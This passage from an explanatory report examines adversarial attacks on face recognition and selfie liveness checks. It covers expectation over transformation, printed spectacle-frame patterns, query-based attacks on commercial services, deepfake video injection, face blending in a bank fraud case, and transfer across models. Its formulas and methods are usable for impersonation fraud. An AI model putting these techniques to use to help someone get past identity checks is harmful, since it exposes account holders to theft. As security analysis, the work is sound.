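| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

The single-step method is crude because it changes every pixel by the full amount. Multi-step methods find subtler combinations of pixel values, which Kurakin and colleagues suggested are more likely to be destroyed by printing and photographing. They also tested simulated distortions one at a time. Changes in brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, in some cases 80% to 90% of the multi-step attacks.

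Printing only the pictures that fool the network most convincingly on screen does not always help an attacker. The researchers tested pictures that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence. With the largest change to the pictures, the camera undid only 5.1% of the single-step attacks, but it undid 60% of those made with small steps away from the correct label, compared with 40.4% for pictures chosen at random. High confidence on screen apparently came from fine details that did not survive printing.

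These results are stronger evidence for dodging than for impersonation. With the single step and the largest change, the network correctly classified 36.4% of the photographed adversarial pictures, compared with 79.8% of the photographed originals. With steps towards the least likely label, which is the closest of the three methods to impersonation, the figures were 60.0% and 71.1%, so the attack made little difference. Even that difference overstates the attack's success at impersonation, because any wrong label counted, not only the one the attacker wanted. However, Kurakin and colleagues regarded their success rates as a lower bound because they had not tried to prepare their pictures for the camera.

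They also showed printed pictures to a phone app that used a different model, and the app misclassified some of them. This suggests that transfer can work through a camera, but they presented the test as a demonstration and gave no success rate.

### Expectation over transformation

Some researchers concluded from this fragility that physical attacks weren't a threat, according to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by making the camera part of the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for a pattern that works on average over many ways of photographing it. The attacker searches for the x′ that maximises

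E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))], averaged over t drawn from T

Here t is one transformation of the picture, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or camera noise, and T is the range of transformations the attacker wants to allow for. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's chosen label y after the transformation. d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises that difference. Nobody can calculate the average over every possible photograph, so the attacker draws a few random transformations at each step and follows their average gradient.

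Suppose, with invented numbers, that pattern A raises the score for the chosen label by 4 from the front but lowers it by 2 from the side, while pattern B raises it by 2 from both. An attacker who considers only the front view picks A. Across both views, A raises the score by an average of 1 and B by an average of 2, so an attacker using EOT picks B. An attacker targeting a face matcher could replace the probability in the formula with the similarity to the victim's embedding.

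Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation on Inception v3. They altered 1,000 pictures, each with a randomly chosen target label, and tested each picture under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time. For simulated three-dimensional objects, which have to fool the network from all sides, the average was 83.4%.

They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photos of each while walking around them. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photos, as another wrong class in 16, and correctly in two. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 photos, as another wrong class in 31, and correctly in ten. When the network chose a wrong class other than the target, it was often a related one, such as revolver or coffee. Those errors would be good enough for dodging but not for impersonation.

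An alteration usually has to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations, and the method does not guarantee that it will work outside the chosen range. A selfie check might need a narrower range than the printed turtle did, because the attacker controls the phone, the distance and the lighting, but instructions to move the head would widen it again. The two printed objects show that an attacker can make a model output a chosen label through a real camera. However, two objects are a small sample, and the attackers had full access to the model, which recognises objects rather than faces.

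### The printed spectacle frame

The best-known attack on face recognition came slightly earlier. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured patterns on glossy paper and stuck them to the front of ordinary glasses. The printing cost about 22 cents a pair.

The researchers first altered the whole face in digital photos. When they could change any pixel, every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 out of 255 per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, which would have hidden such small changes. People also can't recolor their skin that precisely. Glasses cover only about 6.5% of the picture, but the attacker can change that part as much as they like.

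To compute the pattern r for the frames, the researchers combined three aims:

minimise Σ loss(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The first term decreases as the model assigns the target a higher probability. The researchers summed this term over a set of photos of the wearer so that the pattern would work for more than one pose. They also moved and tilted the frames slightly at random during the search, which resembles EOT with a much narrower range of transformations.

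TV, or total variation, keeps the pattern smooth, because cameras capture sharp differences between neighbouring pixels poorly. For each pixel, it squares the differences from the neighbours below and to the right, adds the squares, and takes the square root. A patch of uniform colour contributes nothing, and a pixel with differences of 0.3 and 0.4 contributes √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances between the pixel's colour and every printable colour. Suppose a printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.3 would score 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while a pixel of 0.2 would score 0. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of smoothness and printability relative to fooling the model. The search could take more than four hours on a laptop.

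Sharif and colleagues used three models. The first, which Rozsa and colleagues also attacked, was a published face network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. Impersonation with digital glasses succeeded in about 92% of attempts on this model. For the physical tests, the researchers needed models that could recognise the researchers' own faces, so they adapted the network to recognise ten people in one version and 143 in another. These versions correctly identified the person in about 97% of ordinary photos.

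Three of the researchers, Bauer, Bhagavatula and Sharif, then wore the glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression while changing their pose slightly. Each percentage below is a share of the photos from one session. The last column counts only photos for which the model's confidence also passed a threshold.

| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
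|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.2% | Sharif | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | Sharif | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for everyone, although Sharif needed larger frames to fool the ten-person model. He was the only one of the three whose training photos showed him in glasses, so the researchers suspected that the model associated glasses with him. Impersonation results varied much more. With the threshold, two of the six attempts worked in every photo, one worked in about three quarters of them, one in about half, and two never worked, for an average of 54%. Success seems to depend heavily on who is impersonating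 whom.

The thresholds were also lenient. On the 143-person model, the researchers chose a threshold that wrongly accepted 0.4% of ordinary photos, 40 times the rate that NIST now requires. When they tried to eliminate these errors, the model accepted only 41% of genuine photos. A better matcher with a stricter threshold might have stopped more of the attacks, though perhaps not Bauer's impersonation of Malkovich, since the model gave Malkovich an average probability of 0.99.

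The models also performed a different task from a login check. They picked the most likely person from a list that included the attackers, so a pattern had to make the target more likely than everyone else on the list, including the wearer. In a one-to-one check like a login, the attacker has to reach a fixed score instead. The results of Rozsa and colleagues suggest that this is, if anything, easier, but they measured it only with digital pictures.

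### A commercial service without access to the model

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face recognition service, without knowing its internals. They registered the same ten people with it and searched for patterns on digital glasses by trial and error. The service returned the three most likely names with a confidence score for each, and the researchers used these scores to choose which patterns to refine. If the target wasn't among the three names, they first aimed for somebody who was.

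The researchers tried four pairs of attacker and target, with three runs each, and every run succeeded. The average number of queries for each pair was 25, 59, 109 and 134. Randomly coloured glasses fooled the service for several pictures straight away, so the researchers considered dodging too easy to study further.

The researchers concluded that limits on queries won't always stop such an attack. At a login, however, even 25 tries would far exceed a cap like Google's two attempts, and Face Check withheld the score this kind of search depends on. These protections are weaker if the matcher's maker sells access to the same model elsewhere, because a cap on logins doesn't limit queries made there. The researchers never printed the patterns they found for Face++, so they showed impersonation without access to the model only digitally. Their physical impersonations used access to the model.

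### A harder test in 2019

The same team repeated the physical experiment under tougher conditions in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019). This time the wearers moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle while the researchers recorded video. The team attacked four models, two of them based on a different face recognition network.

The 2016 method did considerably worse. Dodging succeeded in 67% of video frames on average and impersonation in only 31%. In six of the 12 impersonation attempts, the method didn't fool the model in any frame. The earlier results evidently depended on the wearer keeping fairly still.

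In a new method, the researchers trained a neural network to produce patterns that resemble the designs of real glasses and also fool the face recognition model. They fitted the patterns digitally to photos of the wearer in many poses. This method raised the success rate to 97% for dodging and 68% for impersonation. In a separate test with a fixed pose and lighting that ranged from a dim corridor to a bright shop, the rates were 96% and 61%. The researchers had to model how light affects the printed colours to get these results. Without this step, one wearer's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%.

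The 68% average overstates the danger to any particular person, because when an attempt at impersonation failed, the researchers picked another target at random. In one case they reached the fourth target before they succeeded. The average may be a fairer guide to the chances of a thief with a long list of stolen passwords, who can try the attack on their own computer first and go after the owners for whom it works. It also does not take the researchers' thresholds into account. The share of frames that passed them averaged about 37%, and in four of the 12 attempts no frame passed.

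### From the laboratory to the login

Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial objects "are a practical concern for real world systems". The argument that this applies to face checks starts from the claim that the flaw lies in the model. If so, a better camera won't remove it and might even capture a printed pattern more faithfully. A low false match rate doesn't rule out the flaw either. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example, so an image crafted on one model might also fool a private one.

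The attacker can also choose whom to impersonate, which is necessary when using a particular person's stolen password. An ordinary impostor has to rely on a chance resemblance to the victim. Bauer, for example, a 41-year-old man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in most of his photos.

These experiments are weakest as evidence about real logins when the attacker lacks the model. None of the physical tests measured how often a printed pattern makes an unfamiliar matcher accept the attacker as a chosen person, though later work addresses this more directly. The experiments also didn't include a liveness check. Critics such as Graese and Gilmer doubt that the attacks matter much outside the laboratory.

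The last part of the argument is that the accessory can look innocent. Sharif and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that people wear glasses anyway, so an attacker could plausibly deny attempting an attack. But *Invisible Mask* (2018), which proposed a rival attack using infrared light, called the printed frames conspicuous. In the 2019 study, participants could tell patterns made with the older method from those of real glasses, but the researchers reported that the new method produced less noticeable ones.

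This dispute matters more at an airport than at a login. Someone taking a selfie at home has no bystanders, as the 2019 study acknowledged about unlocking a phone. People may look at the picture later, but usually because the software has rejected it, as at Uber. A successful impersonation produces a match, so no reviewer would see the strange glasses under that arrangement.

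## The case that simpler attacks matter more

If nobody watches a person take a login selfie, an attacker has little reason to hide a crafted pattern, and perhaps no reason to craft one. A thief with the victim's password and photo could instead try to fool the software with an animated version of the photo. Sceptics add that the small alterations in most research tend to stop working when photographed under ordinary conditions, and that real attackers seldom need to keep their alterations small.

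### Small alterations and ordinary image capture

In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Graese, Rozsa and Boult tested the point about photography on handwritten digits, with bank cheques in mind. They took the attacks seriously, and Rozsa and Boult also worked on the experiment in which altered celebrity photos fooled a face matcher every time.

The researchers used a small neural network that reads 98.96% of ordinary digits correctly. They tested it on 10,000 adversarial examples from each of two methods. One was the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the other was a proportional method, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient and leaves a fainter pattern. Every example fooled the network at first.

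Graese and colleagues then printed a picture, scanned it and noted what had changed, so that they could simulate the same flaws on all the examples. The flaws were a shift of one pixel, some noise, a slight blur, and a crop of one pixel in each direction, after which the picture is stretched back to size. They also tried having the network classify five overlapping crops and add up the results, and binarisation, which turns every pixel black or white. Recognition software often includes these two steps. The table gives the share of digits the network read correctly after each treatment.

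| Treatment | Ordinary digits | Single-step examples | Proportional examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Shift | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
| Blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| Crop and resize | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four flaws | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
| Five crops | 98.67% | 90.94% | 81.66% |
| Binarisation | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

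Binarisation works so well because the digits are already almost pure black and white. If an attacker raises a black background pixel from 0 to 0.2, software with a cut-off of 0.5 sets it back to 0. Binarisation is no use for selfies, because it would remove most of the shading that a face matcher presumably needs. The other treatments are more relevant, because a phone camera adds blur and noise, and face matching software crops and resizes the picture when it aligns the face.

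Graese and colleagues limited their claim that adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat" to text recognition. They also ran a small test on 15,000 altered photographs of objects and scenes, using a larger network. After all four flaws, the network labelled only 63% correctly, though the right label was among its top five guesses for 89.95%. The researchers asked for further work on such pictures before anyone judged the threat. In Kurakin's camera test from the same year, photography also undid many alterations, but not all.

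The test also somewhat favours the defender. For the single-step examples, the attack increased the change only until the network made a mistake, so each picture was only just misclassified and a slight disturbance could reverse the error. An attacker who expects a camera would make a larger change or account for the camera's effects in the optimisation, as expectation over transformation does.

The researchers extended their argument to video. Suppose a self-driving car's camera films an altered road sign and the network reads each frame correctly 90% of the time. They put the chance that it misreads 15 of the 30 frames in one second at about one in a million, although their formula gives about one in six million. The calculation treats the frames as independent, but they all show the same altered object, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Bauer's printed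 glasses got him identified as John Malkovich in every photo of a session. The many frames in a selfie video may therefore add little protection.

Graese and colleagues made an exception for attackers who submit an image file directly, without a camera in between, for instance to get past an image filter. An attacker who injects false data into a selfie check also bypasses the camera, which removes most of the protection that blur and noise provide.

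### What the attacker is free to submit

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticises most research on defences for assuming that the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers would face those limits and couldn't find one. For example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

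They classify attackers mainly by what the attacker may submit. They also consider whether the attacker wants one specific error (impersonation, in face recognition) or any error (dodging), how much the attacker knows about the model, and whether the attacker acts before or after the defender has fixed the system. The last column below applies the main distinction to a login selfie.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Does it bind someone attacking a login selfie? |
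|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given picture with a change that nobody can detect | None found | No, because nobody has an original to compare |
| Content-preserving change | A given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, altered to evade a copyright filter | No, because the picture needn't still show the attacker |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise worn past security guards | Only if a person looks at the selfie |
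| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | Spam, which has to deliver its advertisement | No, because the selfie delivers nothing |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | This is the usual case if software decides alone |

An attacker at a login is therefore in about the same position as the phone thief. The physical world still limits what an attacker can hold up to a camera, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that as a separate matter. The classification also has a gap for selfie checks, because it covers only whether a person would find the input suspicious. Liveness-check software also looks for suspicious input, so the attacker is less free than the last row suggests.

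Gilmer and colleagues criticised the printed-glasses attack by Sharif and colleagues on similar grounds. They argued that an intruder at a guarded door would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise that fools both the camera and the guard than glasses that fool only the camera. This part of the criticism doesn't apply to a login, which has no guard.

They also showed how little skill an attacker may need when the changes don't have to be small. They tested the best available defence for a network that reads handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that used small changes, by drawing a straight line at a random angle across each digit. It took a median of six tries to make the network err, and the attack required no knowledge of the model. Any mistake counted, so the result is more relevant to dodging than to impersonation.

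The simplest attack in the paper alters nothing. In a "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary pictures and hopes that the model gets one wrong. At a login, this is the zero-effort impostor whom the false match rate describes. Many defences against adversarial examples make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures, and so make this attack easier. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often crafted attacks occur. Suppose it lowers ordinary accuracy by L and raises accuracy under attack by G. If every error costs the same, it pays off when the share of inputs that come from such attackers exceeds

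L / (L + G)

If a hypothetical defence lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary selfies and gained 48 on crafted ones, it would break even when crafted selfies made up 2/50, or 4%, of logins. Gilmer and colleagues report a break-even share of 7.1% for one real defence. Crafted selfies surely make up a much smaller share of logins than that. However, letting in a thief usually does far more harm than asking the owner for another selfie, so a service could rationally use the defence at a lower share.

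Goodfellow, who had earlier devised the single-step attack, co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it. His colleagues suggested that a model that makes fewer mistakes overall should be harder to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of mistakes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them on other models. A single-step attack explores only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, yet it finds an error in most undefended models.

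Gilmer and colleagues also argue that if an attacker can succeed without making the model mislabel anything, research on mislabelling may be missing the real weakness. This applies directly to selfies, because an attacker can use a convincing video of the victim's face. The face matcher correctly matches the video to the victim, and only the liveness check fails.

### Face swaps against commercial liveness checks

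In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how often commercial services make that mistake. They built LiveBugger, a test system that produces deepfakes (synthetic pictures or videos of real people). Some of its methods put the victim's face onto a video of somebody else, and others animate the victim's photo with another person's movements. Every method works with just one photo of the victim and no knowledge of the service's models.

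The main targets were six large Chinese vendors, which the researchers kept anonymous. An attack counted as a success only if the fake passed the liveness check, the face match and, where the vendor had one, a deepfake detector. With the best methods, the results were as follows:

- For a single picture, fakes succeeded more than 95% of the time at two vendors, and 78% and 56% of the time at two others.
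- For a silent video, the best method at each of the five vendors that offered the check succeeded more than 40% of the time, and at one it succeeded more than 90% of the time.
- For a video in which the user reads out random digits, fakes succeeded more than 60% of the time at one vendor.
- For a video with head or face movements on request, fakes succeeded up to 80% of the time at one vendor.

Reading out digits added little security because most of the vendors checked the sound and the face separately. One advertised that it compared the speaker's lips with the words, but it accepted a video in which the lips didn't move. Another vendor did compare them, and it rejected every fake until the researchers based the fakes on footage of someone speaking the right digits.

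Asking users to make movements did little better. At a German company, fakes succeeded 84% of the time without requested movements and 82% with them. The company had passed tests under ISO 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, but Li and colleagues sent their files straight to the service. Their replay attacks hardly ever worked, so the vendors seem to have defended fairly well against the attack that everyone tested for.

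The deepfake detectors sometimes passed fake videos more often than genuine ones. One vendor's detector passed about 60% of the videos made with one face-swapping method but only 37% of the genuine videos. The genuine videos came from a research collection, and people recording themselves for the service would probably have passed more often.

The evidence most relevant to a login comes from attacks on four working apps belonging to an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city government. Five volunteers registered accounts in the normal way, and the researchers attacked these accounts with their permission by feeding the app fake video in place of the camera's output. They got past the face check in all four apps. The service already held the enrolment image, as it would for a returning customer. However, the researchers didn't have to beat any screening of unfamiliar devices,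 and they reported no success rates for the apps.

The researchers did not get past one vendor's demonstration app, which checked whether successive frames were consistent with each other. It classified the first fakes as fake with a confidence of 0.99, and better footage lowered this to about 0.5. The vendors confirmed the study's findings, and one announced a deepfake detection project in response. The services and the fakes are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to any service in 2026.

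### Tools for sale

Li and colleagues had to build their own system, but a fraudster can get much of the software ready-made. For the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), researchers collected 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera injection tools to find out whether they could defeat the checks that banks run on new customers. People had discussed these tools on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025.

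Five of the 17 face-swapping tools could work in real time. Three of those five could also pass the result to other software as if it came from a camera, so an attacker could use them in a live check. Six tools reproduced subtle expressions, and only two worked well in poor lighting, mainly with still or pre-recorded material. Most of the tools were meant for entertainment.

These findings rest entirely on the tools' documentation and websites. The researchers didn't test the face-swapping tools, so the count of five shows only what the makers advertise. Some makers may exaggerate, and a tool built for jokes on social media might work better against a bank than its documentation suggests.

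Three of the eight injection tools were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Only three could stream live video. Most lost synchronization when a check asked for random movements. Half required the user to remove the phone's built-in restrictions, which an app can often detect. Some injection methods got past checks that ran in a web browser, but they generally failed against modern apps that verify their own integrity.

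According to the study's summary, a few tools already impersonate people well enough to undermine such checks. The detailed findings are more cautious and describe most injection tools as limited against modern systems. They are also more persuasive, because they at least show where the tools fail, but they don't rule out success against older or cheaper checks.

### Demonstrations and disguises

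In March 2026 Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, presented several of his own attacks. According to WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, he used AI-generated images and free software to open a real bank account in the name of a person who didn't exist. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* adds that he doctored an identity document and injected a video to pass the liveness check. He then closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked the method.

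Moore also had himself added to a watchlist at a London railway station and walked through the monitored area. Software replaced his face with Tom Cruise's in the camera feed, and the recognition system didn't flag him. However, Moore had access to the feed, which a wanted person walking past somebody else's camera normally doesn't have.

Neither demonstration was an attack on a login. When Moore opened the account, he supplied both the document and the face, so they only had to match each other, and at the station he only had to avoid a match. The bank demonstration is still relevant to logins because it shows that one bank's liveness check accepted injected video.

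Physical disguises can be simple too. Fortune (2019) reported that the AI company Kneron used high-quality 3D masks to make purchases through Alipay and WeChat in Asian shops. This is closer to a login, since the face replaced an existing customer's PIN or fingerprint. However, Kneron ran and publicised the test itself, and payment terminals may have improved since. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) devised 120 ways to avoid recognition and tested 50 of them in a laboratory. Nineteen worked, but none was an attempt to impersonate someone else.

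### Cases that reached the police and the courts

In the best-documented criminal case, an Amsterdam court sentenced a man on 17 June 2026 to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended. He had used manipulated photos to open 47 accounts at the bank ABN Amro in other people's names, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). Other fraudsters used some of the accounts to collect money from victims of fake bank help-desk calls.

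Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* describes three methods the man used. In some cases he submitted a selfie that blended his own face with the face on the identity document, in others he put the blend on the document itself, and in others he pasted another existing photo of the victim onto the document. He had obtained some of the documents by posing as a landlord and asking would-be tenants for copies.

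A blend can work because its embedding may lie between those of the two faces. In the earlier example with two numbers per face, the stranger's embedding was (1, 0) and the owner's was (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0.6. If a blend of their faces lands exactly halfway between, its similarity to each of them is 0.89. At a match threshold of 0.7, the software would not match the stranger to the owner, but it would match the blend to both. A document with a blended photo therefore lets the fraudster use his own live face. This trick depends on the applicant supplying the reference picture, so it suits account opening. It wouldn't help at a login unless the attacker had also tampered with the enrolment image.

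The bank became suspicious when it found an account with a woman's passport photo and a man's selfie, according to prosecutors cited in Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. If the check compared the two pictures at all, it accepted a very poor match. Prosecutors also said false biometric data had been injected into the system. The defendant claimed he had answered a TikTok job advertisement and thought his face would appear only in AI videos, according to Sözcü's *Yapay zeka kullanarak 46 sahte banka hesabı açtı*.

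Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia over 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates in the names of more than 30 people. He allegedly appeared on video calls with a forged identity card while software changed his face to match it. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) reported that the fake face failed for a moment during one call and revealed his own. Police haven't disclosed how many attempts succeeded, so the case shows that criminals try this but not how well it works.

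An Indian case is closer to a login because the victims were already enrolled. Police in Gujarat say a gang turned social media photos into short videos of people blinking, then played these on a screen in front of equipment that checks faces for Aadhaar, India's national identity system. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reported that passing this check let the gang change the mobile number linked to a victim's identity. One-time codes, which are also a second factor, then went to the gang's phones, and its members opened bank accounts and took out loans in the victims' names. NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* reported three more arrests after the first four.

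No court has confirmed these allegations. If they are accurate, a simple presentation attack fooled equipment in an official process, although replays had hardly ever worked against the commercial services that Li and colleagues tested. Results from one liveness check evidently don't apply to another.

In June 2026 India's home ministry warned that deepfakes could defeat account recovery and give criminals access to existing accounts. According to ETV Bharat's *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (2026), fraudsters lure people into video calls and record them blinking, speaking and turning their heads. Liveness checks typically request these movements. The reports of the warning give no count of cases. *MHA’s Deepfake Alert Signals New Front In India’s Battle Against Cyber Fraud* (Debroy, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Pavan Duggal, who cautioned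 that the concern wasn't that every system could be fooled today.

Such fraud dates back to at least 2019, when two men created 76 fake accounts at a local bank, according to a 2023 talk at the security conference Black Hat. The talk also listed a 2020 prosecution over fake tax invoices that criminals had produced by exploiting face recognition on a government website. Li and colleagues mention what appears to be the same tax case and value the invoices at $76.2 million. No report on any of these cases mentions a pattern optimised against a face matcher.

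### Why cheap attacks don't settle the matter

That absence is reasonable evidence that criminals haven't needed crafted patterns so far, but much weaker evidence that the patterns wouldn't work. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because the Spanish suspect's software failed during a call and the Amsterdam bank found a man's selfie beside a woman's passport. An attack without such mistakes would be harder to notice. Victims would eventually notice the missing money, but investigators might never learn how the thief passed the check.

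Attackers presumably choose a method by its price and its chance of success. On average, the cost of one successful attack is

cost per attempt / chance of success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face swap costs €20 per attempt and works 40% of the time, while a crafted picture costs €200 and works 20% of the time. Each success costs €50 with the face swap and €1,000 with the crafted picture, so an attacker would choose the face swap. If a better liveness check cuts the face swap's success rate to 1%, its cost per success rises to €2,000. The crafted picture is then cheaper, provided the new check doesn't stop it too. A cap on attempts strengthens this effect, because with two tries, a method that works 1% of the time gets in only about 2% of the time, however cheap it is.

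The World Economic Forum expects this kind of shift among the simpler attacks, with presentation attacks persisting for now and injection attacks growing as more services ask users to move during checks. It cites a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, reported by iProov, and an 88% increase in 2025, reported by Jumio. Both companies sell identity checks, and the Forum's study doesn't give the baseline for either increase.

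The division between simple and crafted attacks is also less clear than the debate suggests. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. That definition includes a face swap that fools a liveness check, so part of the disagreement is about words. The techniques also overlap. Li and colleagues trained one of their deepfake methods against a second network that distinguished fake videos from real ones. This raised the share of its videos that passed one vendor's deepfake detector from 33% to 46%. The training required no access to the vendor's detector, and the improved videos looked no different to a human viewer.

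An attacker who can inject video and has a photo of the victim hardly needs a crafted alteration to fool the face matcher, because the injected face is already the victim's. The alteration would be more useful against the software that decides whether the video is real.

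## Whether a crafted pattern survives the camera and fools an unseen system

A crafted pattern is mainly useful to an attacker who can't inject video and has to stand in front of a real camera. The camera loses part of the pattern, and the face matcher is usually a private model the attacker has never seen. Most of the experiments from 2014 to 2019 involved only one of these difficulties.

### What the camera loses

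According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, a pattern loses information twice, first when the attacker turns the file into a physical object and again when the camera turns that object back into pixels. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and the result also depends on the printer's resolution and on how well the material, such as paper or silk, holds ink. Attackers can avoid some of this loss by using only shades of grey or by showing the pattern on a phone screen.

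The pattern then loses fine detail when the software shrinks the picture. Many open face models reduce the face to 112 by 112 pixels, 12,544 in all. Glasses that cover 6.5% of such a picture get about 815 pixels, however finely the attacker prints them. If a pattern has black and white stripes (0 and 1), each one pixel wide, and the software halves the picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, every pair becomes 0.5 and the stripes turn plain grey. Distance also reduces detail, because a face twice as far away fills only a quarter as many pixels.

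Poor focus and movement also average neighbouring pixels, and compression discards fine variation. Large, coarse patterns survive all of these effects better than fine ones. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier attack in which enlarging the stickers from 0.5% to 2.5% of the picture raised the success rate from 10% to about 90%.

The viewing angle changes the pattern's apparent shape. A flat patch turned 30 degrees away from the camera looks 13% narrower, and at 60 degrees it looks half as wide. Parts of a patch wrapped around a face turn away by different amounts, and the nose can hide some of it. Uniform dimming does less harm, judging by Kurakin's tests with printed pictures. But a coloured lamp changes some colours more than others, and glare from glossy paper can hide part of the pattern.

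Alignment is a problem specific to faces. An attacker designs the pattern for a certain place in the aligned picture, but the patch can slip or move when the wearer frowns. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, found that trimming the top of a forehead patch made little difference, but trimming the bottom, just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated its effect. A patch worn slightly too high might therefore fail.

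Expectation over transformation allows for many of these changes, and someone attacking a selfie check can also practise beforehand.

### Building the pattern on a different model

A pattern is more likely to transfer if the attacker builds it on several open models. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, used three open models at once to design patches that stop a camera from recognising someone. An attacker who wanted to impersonate a victim could use the same idea and look for the pattern p that maximises

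[cos(F₁(x + p), F₁(v)) + … + cos(Fₙ(x + p), Fₙ(v))] / n

Here x + p is the attacker's face with the pattern on it, v is a photo of the victim, and F₁ to Fₙ are the embeddings from the n open models. Averaging rules out patterns that exploit a quirk of a single model, because those patterns would probably not work on the target.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, measured how much less effective an attack is on systems other than the one it was built on. They digitally added patterns to one celebrity's photo in each of 400 pairs to make it match the other celebrity. The figures below are for patterns built on ArcFace, a widely used open model. The researchers didn't disclose whether the commercial service was Amazon, Face++ or Tencent.

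| Pattern | ArcFace itself | Three other open models | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, around the eyes | 99.0% | 34.5% to 49.0% | 16.3% |
| Flat, eyes and nose | 99.5% | 73.8% to 87.8% | 36.3% |
| 3D, around the eyes | 96.5% | 59.0% to 71.0% | 53.8% |
| 3D, eyes and nose | 100% | 82.0% to 95.0% | 87.0% |

The flat patterns used expectation over transformation and worked almost every time on the model used to make them. On the commercial service, the smaller pattern failed in five of six cases. An attack's success rate with full access to the model is therefore a poor predictor of its success without that access.

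The three-dimensional patterns transferred much better. Yang and colleagues used a statistical model of real faces to describe each face with 224 numbers for its shape, expression and colouring. The search could change only these numbers, so it always produced something that resembled part of a face. Starting the search from the victim's own features, fitted to the attacker's pose, also helped. For patterns built on another open model, it raised success on the commercial service to 84.8%, from 45.3% when the search started from random noise.

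This suggests that the pattern transfers better because all face matchers have to recognise the victim's eyes and nose, while they may react differently to an arbitrary pattern. The more the attacker's pattern looks like the victim, the less it depends on a flaw in any one model, and the harder it is to distinguish from an ordinary mask.

A stricter match threshold makes transfer harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's patterns all pass on the open model, and that their similarity scores on the unseen matcher follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.4, 69% of them pass, compared with 7% at 0.6 and fewer than 1% at 0.7. Yang and colleagues used the threshold that gave each open model its best accuracy on ordinary pairs, which is probably far more lenient than a login check would be.

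### Learning from the system's answers

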